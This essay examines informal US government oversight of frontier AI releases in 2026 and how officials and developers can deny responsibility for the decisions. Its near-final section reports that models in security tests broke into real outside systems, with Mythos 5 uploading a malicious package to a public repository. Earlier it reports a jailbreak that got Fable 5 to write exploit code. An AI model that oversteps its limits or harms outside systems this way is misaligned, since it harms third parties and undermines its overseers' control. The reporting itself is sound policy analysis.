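# Deniable Authority in Informal AI Oversight: Who Answers When a Reviewed Model Causes Harm

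## How the US government came to shape AI releases by request

Informal AI oversight is government influence over the release of AI models through requests, private testing and unpublished standards, without a statute or binding order. It became a regular practice in the United States during 2026. Officials asked companies to hold back new models, examined the models in private and told the companies when they had no remaining objections. During the same months, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that disclaims any power to license AI. Deniable authority is power over someone else's decision, used so that its holder can later deny having made that decision. The problem arises when officials examine a model and raise no objection, and the model then does serious damage. The officials can say that the company chose to release it, and the company can say that the government examined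 it first.

The models at issue are frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, defines these as general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced models. Because the definition depends on today's models, a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. The paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading American developers, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as others building advanced models.

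### Mythos and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, announced a model called Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, Mythos could on its own find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the program's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. It had found thousands of serious bugs, some of them decades old. Software companies can use such findings to fix their products, but a criminal group or hostile state can also use them to break into a bank or power company, and needs only one unpatched flaw to do so.

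Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and shared a preview with about 50 organizations so they could fix their own software. When it proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government. The objection came weeks before any executive order on the subject. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, later complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the claim (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

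Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic had sued.

The government did have an office that could examine such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and refocused it on standards and national security. The office announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. On May 5, 2026, it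 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before their public release and sometimes again afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that remain unreleased. The evaluators look for abilities that bear on national security. The Next Web lists helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and acting autonomously in ways that could be hard to control. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

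CAISI is small and has no power to act on what it finds. The Next Web put its staff at fewer than 200. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) gave its operating budget as $15 million, against the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it would need to do the work Trump's AI action plan assigns to it. A company can withdraw from its agreement at any time, and the center cannot demand documents or delay a release. An evaluation by CAISI therefore ends in findings and suggestions for the developer, which became awkward a few weeks later when people began to talk as if it ended in a verdict.

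### What Executive Order 14409 offers developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3 deals with new models, and it gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things together. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers. The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3(b) sets out three steps that the framework should make possible:

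1. A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply during that time.
3. A developer can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organizations that will have early access. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

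Under section 3(b), the 30 days run up to the release to other trusted partners, which comes before the public release. Journalists often get this wrong. O'Brien, for example, described a framework for vetting AI systems "for up to 30 days before their public release". The Congressional Research Service described the period correctly in its summary of the order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

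The mistake hides the stage when selected partners have the model. A covered model goes to the government, then to those partners, and then to the public, and the order sets no limit on the time between partner access and public release. A developer could give officials the full 30 days, spend another two months with partners and still stay within the framework. During those two months, organizations that officials had helped to choose would have the model.

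No official approves or refuses a release at any of the three steps. The NSA director makes the only formal finding, which is whether a model is covered, and section 3(c) disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer that completes every step receives no document granting permission, and does not legally need one.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, one week after the order, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards, which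 means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Fable 5 was therefore a reviewed model, one that government testers had examined informally before release.

The review protected it for three days, until Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and they can apply even to foreigners in the United States. This directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

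A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause was research at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

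Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also had outside support. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that any risk he saw in it was also posed by other publicly available models.

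In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official instead attributed the controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problems with its release. On that account, the jailbreak mattered less than how Anthropic behaved once it knew about it. The two explanations don't directly conflict, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw.

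Anthropic complied with the government's action but objected to it in the same statement. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and that this action did not meet that standard.

Restoring access took 18 days. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and the government allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return first, but only to a small set of US organizations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

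Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reported, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase of a government finding, and the company had an interest in reporting a favorable one because it had a product to relaunch.

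Anthropic also accepted several security commitments, after which Commerce dropped its licence requirement, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles what the executive order had invited companies to do voluntarily ten days before the directive. The directive was legally binding, but it led to a fuller version of that informal arrangement.

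### The request on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the one led by the National Cyber Director, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated concern was security, and the source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

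OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. According to the same source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The source used the word "approved", but within two weeks the White House was denying that there had been any approval to give.

On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Accounts differ on how customers got access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, that means the company drew up a list and showed it to officials. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported the company as saying that the government had to clear customers first. O'Brien likewise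 wrote that the administration had approved the customers, roughly 20 in all, and that OpenAI had not named them. If one of them had misused the model, whether anyone in government had chosen that customer would have depended on whether OpenAI had submitted its list for approval or only shared it.

OpenAI objected publicly, writing that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who need them. Altman told employees in a memo that the limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term model. In a public post, he called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

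Yet OpenAI also gave another reason for going slowly in the same announcement. It had concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk under its own safety rules. But it said benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it gave this uncertainty as the reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. The company therefore attributed one decision to both the government's request and its own caution. Both explanations may well be true, but anyone who later had to work out whose decision it was would have trouble separating them.

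The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the changes were. The government may therefore have influenced the product as well as its timing, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

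A source told Axios that on Tuesday, July 7, the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that the models would be public on Thursday. OpenAI also said it had a green light from government leadership. A White House official then disputed this account in a statement that Axios added to its story on the lifting of the restrictions, *Scoop* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said. Citing the June 2 order, the official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

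The statement is hard to fault legally, because no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. But it leaves out the request, the vetted customers and the testing of the previous two weeks. It also leaves out OpenAI's own announcement that it had held the models back because the government asked.

Both companies released their models widely after CAISI testing and talks with Lutnick, but the two episodes left different records. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, at a time known to the minute, that it said had legal force, and it later withdrew the controls. For GPT-5.6, the public has OpenAI's statement that the government made a request, an unnamed source's account of which offices made it, and a White House denial that there was any approval to grant. The request was also easier to describe as OpenAI's own choice about its launch schedule, because it held back a product few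 people had seen, while the directive removed one that customers were already using.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress argues that what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models off, and that the government had not suddenly become more forceful. The government could still have applied pressure later, and a source close to the talks had reason to make them sound friendly.

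Criticism came from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Sacks, a member of Trump's circle, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

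### The unpublished framework, and reviews since August

The order's 60-day deadline was August 1. Two days later, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. She also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the administration chose to withhold it even though secrecy rules did not require that.

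Officials went through the framework with companies on August 4. They planned to share the details only with participating companies and not to publish the framework, three sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents after they leaked. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, so a developer that lets anyone download and run its model would fall outside the review, even though nobody can recall such a model after release.

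In June, administration officials also directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The secrecy has since led to a lawsuit.

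Developers can also decline a voluntary review, and in Britain they reportedly have. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its June launch.

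As of December 2026, the US arrangement still depends on companies' consent. The administration has expanded it with the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September, and has continued to make requests. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

Reviewed models have apparently not yet caused serious harm of the kind that these reviews look for. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major cyberattack, a weapon or an infrastructure failure to a reviewed model that customers were using. There have been smaller incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity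 incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department had pulled and later allowed back. But the upload happened in a test that Anthropic was responsible for, so it raises few of the questions that would arise if a customer used a released model in an attack. The lack of a worse case is only mildly reassuring. The framework is unpublished and CAISI's reports are on hold, so outsiders would struggle to learn what the reviewers had known about a model before it caused harm.

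## What makes authority deniable

Deniable authority is not an established legal term, and the definition here is a working one. It has four conditions:

1. An official holds leverage over a developer, such as the power to impose export controls or cut off government contracts.
2. The official communicates something to the developer, and the developer changes its plans at least partly because of that leverage.
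3. No order, rule or other legal act records the decision.
4. Afterwards, the official and the developer can each say that the other one decided.

The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 probably meets all four, since Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. The June directive to Anthropic does not, because the Commerce Department put its decision in a letter with legal force. That left no doubt about who had decided, though Anthropic could still dispute the reasons.

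Several more familiar kinds of influence lack at least one of these conditions.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Why it is not deniable authority |
|---|---|---|
| License | The law forbids an activity without permission, and an official grants or refuses it | The grant or refusal is a legal act by a named office |
| Published guidance | An agency tells a whole industry what it recommends or how it reads the law | Anyone can read what the agency asked for |
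| Contract term | A company accepts an obligation in exchange for something | Both parties signed, and the text shows who promised what |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body publishes good practice, and firms choose whether to follow it | No official steers a particular decision |
| Honest advice | An official shares information or an opinion and leaves the choice to the company | The company acts on the content, and the leverage plays no part |

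Some real arrangements are borderline. CAISI's testing agreements are contracts of a sort, but they give the center no power over release dates. If an official uses a testing meeting to ask for a later launch, that request will not appear in the agreement. The framework under Executive Order 14409 resembles a voluntary standard, but outsiders cannot read it, so they cannot check whether officials asked a developer for something beyond it.

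Advice is the hardest to distinguish from authority, because an official with leverage can also be right. Suppose CAISI's testers show a developer that its safeguards fail, and the developer delays its launch to fix them. If it would have done the same after hearing this from a university researcher, the testers gave it advice. If it would have ignored the researcher but worried about the Commerce Department, it delayed partly because of the leverage. Often even the people who made the decision will not know which it was.

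Officials can deny that they made a request, that it had any force, that it came from their office, or that a clearance meant what the company took it to mean.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, a dispute broke out over whether the government had made any request about code-breaking. Encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages, relies on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

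Axios chief executive VandeHei reported that the administration then asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. VandeHei could not say whether every company had complied. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had complied (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

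Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on December 5 in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the companies had promptly reported these to the government and had worked with it since, including through "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

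They did not mention a request or a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The citation is weak evidence that someone had asked them to slow down.

The NSA responded on December 8, telling Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It said it was working with AI companies to defend against foreign intelligence services, so that the companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described this as pushing back on reports that the agency had asked for a pause.

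In the passages Lotz quoted, the NSA denied slowing technology down but did not address whether it had asked anyone to stop a particular line of research. An official could ask for a pause in code-breaking work and sincerely believe that American AI as a whole would advance faster as a result.

On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" taken it upon itself to decide who gets to see such work, and when. Within four days, the companies jointly described a consultation, Altman, one of their chief executives, described a government decision, and the agency described a collaboration.

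The difference would matter a great deal if the pause itself did harm. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Suppose a hostile state used those months to find a weakness that an American company would have found first. The NSA has already said it wasn't slowing anyone down. The companies could answer that they had followed the government's wishes, but their joint statement leaves them without a public record of having been asked.

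The NSA may yet replace the request with something firmer. Reuters reported that the agency had shared proposed rules with the companies that would require government security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial users could do with the models. The agency was also considering a requirement that it see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A formal rule would at least give the companies a text they could read and challenge.

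VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He said this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or his sources, and "pulled back" may partly refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the public already knew about.

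The meaning of "rejected" is less clear, because no official has the legal power to reject a model. A company may have dropped or reworked a model after the NSA objected, possibly without leaving a public trace. VandeHei concluded that the government's handling of the matter "seems like smart, proactive thinking", so he is less likely to have played up the secrecy to embarrass anyone, but the claim still comes from a single report with few details.

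### Denying the force, the office or the meaning

Even when officials speak in public, they can still deny that their words had any effect, as Brendan Carr did in a dispute over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. In September 2025, after Kimmel remarked on ABC about the alleged killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr went on a podcast and reminded local stations that their licenses came from the FCC. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. Within hours, Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many ABC stations, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended him.

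Carr later denied responsibility, pointing out that every company involved had said "they made these business decisions on their own" (Sperry 2026, *Censorship-by-Proxy*). Sperry, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics, finds the timing hard to reconcile with that. The companies' statements are also weak evidence. A company that gives in to a regulator has little reason to admit it, since the admission would embarrass the company and might annoy the regulator.

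Responsibility is also hard to assign when several offices are involved. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold reported for CNN that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing policy, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had imposed the controls on Anthropic. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, wrote that the request to OpenAI came with a warning call from the Commerce Secretary.

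Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described further rivalries. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Bessent, although he is not directly in charge of AI testing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies believed Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. After a harmful release, any of these offices could somewhat plausibly say another one had been in charge. No official seems to have said this about an AI model so far.

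Officials can deny a clearance in a different way, by accepting that they gave a signal but disputing what it meant. The White House did this in July. After OpenAI announced a green light for GPT-5.6, the White House said that no permission had been "required or granted".

Lutnick's letter of June 26, which let Mythos 5 return to some users, allows a similar argument. He cited "significant progress" on the risks without saying what the risks were or what had changed, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre points out. He might have meant that the jailbreak no longer worked, or only that Anthropic was now cooperating, or that the model was safe enough for the more than one hundred approved organizations. If someone later got around the safeguards, that would prove him wrong about the jailbreak but not about the cooperation.

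The officials may have had no precise meaning in mind. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post from the same day, argued that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If so, asking in a later inquiry what standard the model had passed would not settle what the clearance had meant.

### Regulation by raised eyebrow

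American broadcasters have faced this kind of pressure for decades. Their lawyers call it "regulation by raised eyebrow", which means getting regulated firms to change their conduct through hints and expressed displeasure, without a rule or order. It is unclear who coined the phrase, but American lawyers and judges were using it about the FCC by the 1970s. People in London used to say something similar about the governor of the Bank of England, whose eyebrows were supposedly enough to keep the city's bankers in line.

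The FCC's leverage comes from licenses. A station needs one to broadcast and must renew it periodically, which in the 1970s meant every three years. To renew, it must satisfy the commission that it serves the "public interest", a standard broad enough to let the commission consider program content. The commission seldom has to refuse a renewal. Refusal would destroy the station's business, and even a delayed or contested renewal is expensive, so an owner has good reason to listen when the chairman complains. This leverage extends to the networks, which own stations and depend on local affiliates.

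Sometimes a formal step follows the hint. In April 2026, after Kimmel joked about Melania Trump, she and the president called on ABC to fire him. The FCC then announced an investigation into the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner. It also accelerated its review of ABC's licenses, giving the network 30 days to file renewal applications for all its stations. The order was public, but officials could still deny that it was connected with the joke.

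The family viewing hour is an older case, and much better documented because it led to a trial. In the mid-1970s, members of Congress worried about children seeing violence and obscenity on television urged the FCC to act. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, decided he could "jawbone the networks" into regulating themselves, according to Casebriefs' *Writers Guild Of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Cos*. Between October 1974 and April 1975, he held private meetings with executives of ABC, CBS and NBC and with the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade group. He urged them to adopt policies such as a family viewing hour and warned that formal action might be necessary if self-regulation failed.

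CBS then proposed an amendment to the NAB's television code, and ABC and NBC quickly announced similar policies. LexPlug's *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting* recounts that the NAB adopted the amendment in April 1975, after Wiley had urged it to hurry. Under the new policy, stations were not to show entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience during the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it. It also called for warnings on later programs that might disturb many viewers, according to *It's All In the Family*, a law review article on the dispute. Meanwhile, the FCC sent Congress a report recommending that the commission take no action.

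Television writers, directors and actors sued the FCC, the networks and the NAB, as did Tandem Productions, which made the comedy *All in the Family*. The FCC argued that it had done nothing except send Congress that report. It said the plaintiffs were really objecting to the speeches and informal views of one commissioner, Wiley, and that the commission cannot act without a quorum. The FCC accepted that Wiley had spoken but denied that he had spoken for the commission.

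Judge Warren Ferguson, who heard the case in a federal trial court in California, rejected the networks' argument that the dispute belonged first with the FCC and then with an appeals court. He replied that the relevant statutes covered the commission's "proceedings" and "final orders", and that there had been neither, as the commission itself insisted. He also thought it unfair to let the commission decide a factual dispute about its own conduct.

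In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), the judge ruled for the plaintiffs on the main points. He found that the FCC had improperly pressured the networks and that the networks had improperly taken that pressure into account. Officials could make suggestions about programming, and broadcasters could adopt them, but officials could not use threats. The FCC had also violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, by using informal pressure to avoid the public debate that comes with making a rule. He wrote that the government had to use formal regulation to exercise any power it had over such programs, and he rejected "informal pressure accompanied by self-serving and unconvincing denials of responsibility".

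Ferguson held that broadcasters who stopped using their own judgment and became the government's surrogates had themselves violated the First Amendment, even if they had acted under pressure. The networks and the NAB could therefore owe damages for a policy that the FCC had pressed on them, while sovereign immunity protected the government from paying any. He also refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back to its earlier time, since the broadcasters were entitled to keep the policy if they really wanted it.

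The Ninth Circuit appeals court set the ruling aside in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). It relied on primary jurisdiction, a doctrine under which courts let an expert agency consider a question first, and which Ferguson had held to be irrelevant. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1980, so the FCC itself considered whether it had coerced the networks. In 1983 it found no wrongdoing by its former chairman. Even with a trial, sworn testimony and hundreds of exhibits, the plaintiffs never got a lasting judgment on who had decided.

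### The case for threats, and the case against

Most legal scholars regard this way of governing as an abuse, but Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, thinks it is sometimes the best option. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argued that threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, for example just after the invention of a new technology. He thought they were much harder to justify in mature industries.

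Wu counted warning letters, official speeches and private meetings as threats if they give at least some warning of agency action, but he excluded ordinary reports and guidelines. He assumed that the threats were unenforceable and asked when an agency should use them anyway. He reasoned that the alternatives are bad in a fast-changing industry. A formal rule fixes the law for a long time based on poorly developed facts, and court challenges then prolong the uncertainty. If the agency does nothing, it gives up any public influence during what may be a critical period.

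One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then FCC chairman, who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Madison River settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

Wu was partly answering Lars Noah, a law professor who had written in 1997 about "administrative arm-twisting". Noah used the term for an agency's threats to penalize a firm or withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" compliance with something the agency could not impose directly. He called such threats an "intractable problem" because discretion that wide is so hard to control. The firm usually gives in, so no court considers whether the agency was entitled to ask.

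In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, a reply to Wu, Brito (2014) objects mainly that Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or send its staff to investigate, and the Administrative Procedure Act allows emergency rules when time is short. Brito also asks how an agency without well-developed facts could know it should intervene at all. On the Internet Freedoms, he notes that courts later found repeatedly that the FCC had no authority to impose such requirements. Madison River had paid to end an investigation into conduct that was probably legal.

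Wu's argument fits frontier AI well in one respect, because the facts do change quickly. In April Mythos seemed exceptional, but by late June OpenAI had a model that the administration considered comparable. A detailed rule based on Mythos might have been out of date before it took effect. A request can cover one model for two weeks and then lapse, as the request for GPT-5.6 did.

Brito is right, though, that the government had other ways to learn about models. CAISI was already testing unreleased models, so officials could investigate one without also asking its developer to hold it back. His emergency rules are less help, because an agency can make one only if a statute already lets it regulate the matter. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block any AI permitting scheme without a plausible basis in statute, and the June order did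 not invoke any statute as such a basis.

That gap is also a problem for Wu's argument, which is strongest for an agency that could make a rule and sensibly chooses to wait. An office that asks for a delay because it has no power to require one is doing what Noah described, and the lack of a statute explains the request but also gives reason to doubt it.

Secrecy is a further problem. Powell's speech was public, so every internet provider could read the four freedoms and every critic could argue with them. Wu defended private threats too, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of a jailbreak. But his defense applies only while the industry is unsettled and the facts are unclear, which should eventually change. Outsiders can't tell whether it has changed if they don't know what officials are asking for or why. On balance, Wu's argument supports short requests with stated reasons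 during a period of uncertainty much more than it supports an unpublished framework or a research pause that nobody will officially confirm.

### What developers gain from it

The *Just Security* essay, written soon after the June order, argues that leading developers have good reasons to like the arrangement, so deniability is not something that officials impose on reluctant companies. The essay starts from the "chokepoint effect", the term that political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for some states' ability to control others' access to crucial points in a network. It argues that the Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling such points, rewarding allies and punishing enemies.

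For AI, the chokepoint is early access to the strongest models. The June order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who could in principle keep that privilege indefinitely. Only AI developers have a stated role in designing the framework with the agencies. The essay concludes that large companies can "borrow the legitimacy of the state" while keeping potential competitors out. Companies confident of their influence may get more from informal deals than from a comprehensive law. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners.

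An informal clearance is useful to a developer even if it has no plan to shut out rivals. Anthropic could tell customers that government researchers found its new safeguards extraordinarily strong, and OpenAI could announce a green light. Neither had to accept a published standard that critics could later use to judge the model. Under a real license, the developer would probably have to meet written conditions and could lose the license by breaking them. An informal review also gives a company someone else to blame for an unpopular decision, such as a late launch or a short list of customers.

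This account explains why companies would join a voluntary framework better than it explains what happened next. The June 12 directive applied to Anthropic, one of the supposed insiders. OpenAI complained in public about its own restrictions, and Altman wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Complaining takes little effort, though, and both companies continued to cooperate. Most likely, they feared the government's leverage and also saw advantages in being close to it. If a reviewed model later causes harm, these mixed motives will make it hard for its developer to present itself simply as a victim of pressure.

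### "We would be uncomfortable"

The definition is hardest to apply when an official says very little. Suppose a developer tells the Commerce Department that it will release a model on Thursday. An official replies, "We would be uncomfortable with that," and says nothing else. The developer waits three weeks and then releases the model, and someone uses it to attack a hospital network.

The official has leverage over the developer but has taken no legal act. The official can claim to have only expressed a feeling, and the developer can claim to have only done what the government wanted. The official's words alone can't show whether the leverage changed the developer's plans.

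A test from Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, helps with part of the problem. The law condemns some threats to do something lawful and allows others. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) argues that a threat is wrongfully coercive when it is contrived, meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if no threat had been possible. Suppose the department would have imposed export controls on this model anyway because it honestly considered the model dangerous. Telling the developer in advance is then a considerate warning. If the department would have wanted controls only to make the developer wait, the same remark is a contrived threat.

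But the official in this example did not mention export controls or any other consequence. The developer has to guess what the discomfort would lead to, and its guess will depend on recent events. On June 1, 2026, the developer might have taken the remark as an opinion. After the directive of June 12, a sensible company would have taken it more seriously, even if the official meant nothing by it. The speaker matters too. The remark is probably about the test results if a CAISI engineer makes it while going through them, and about the launch if a cabinet secretary makes it by phone.

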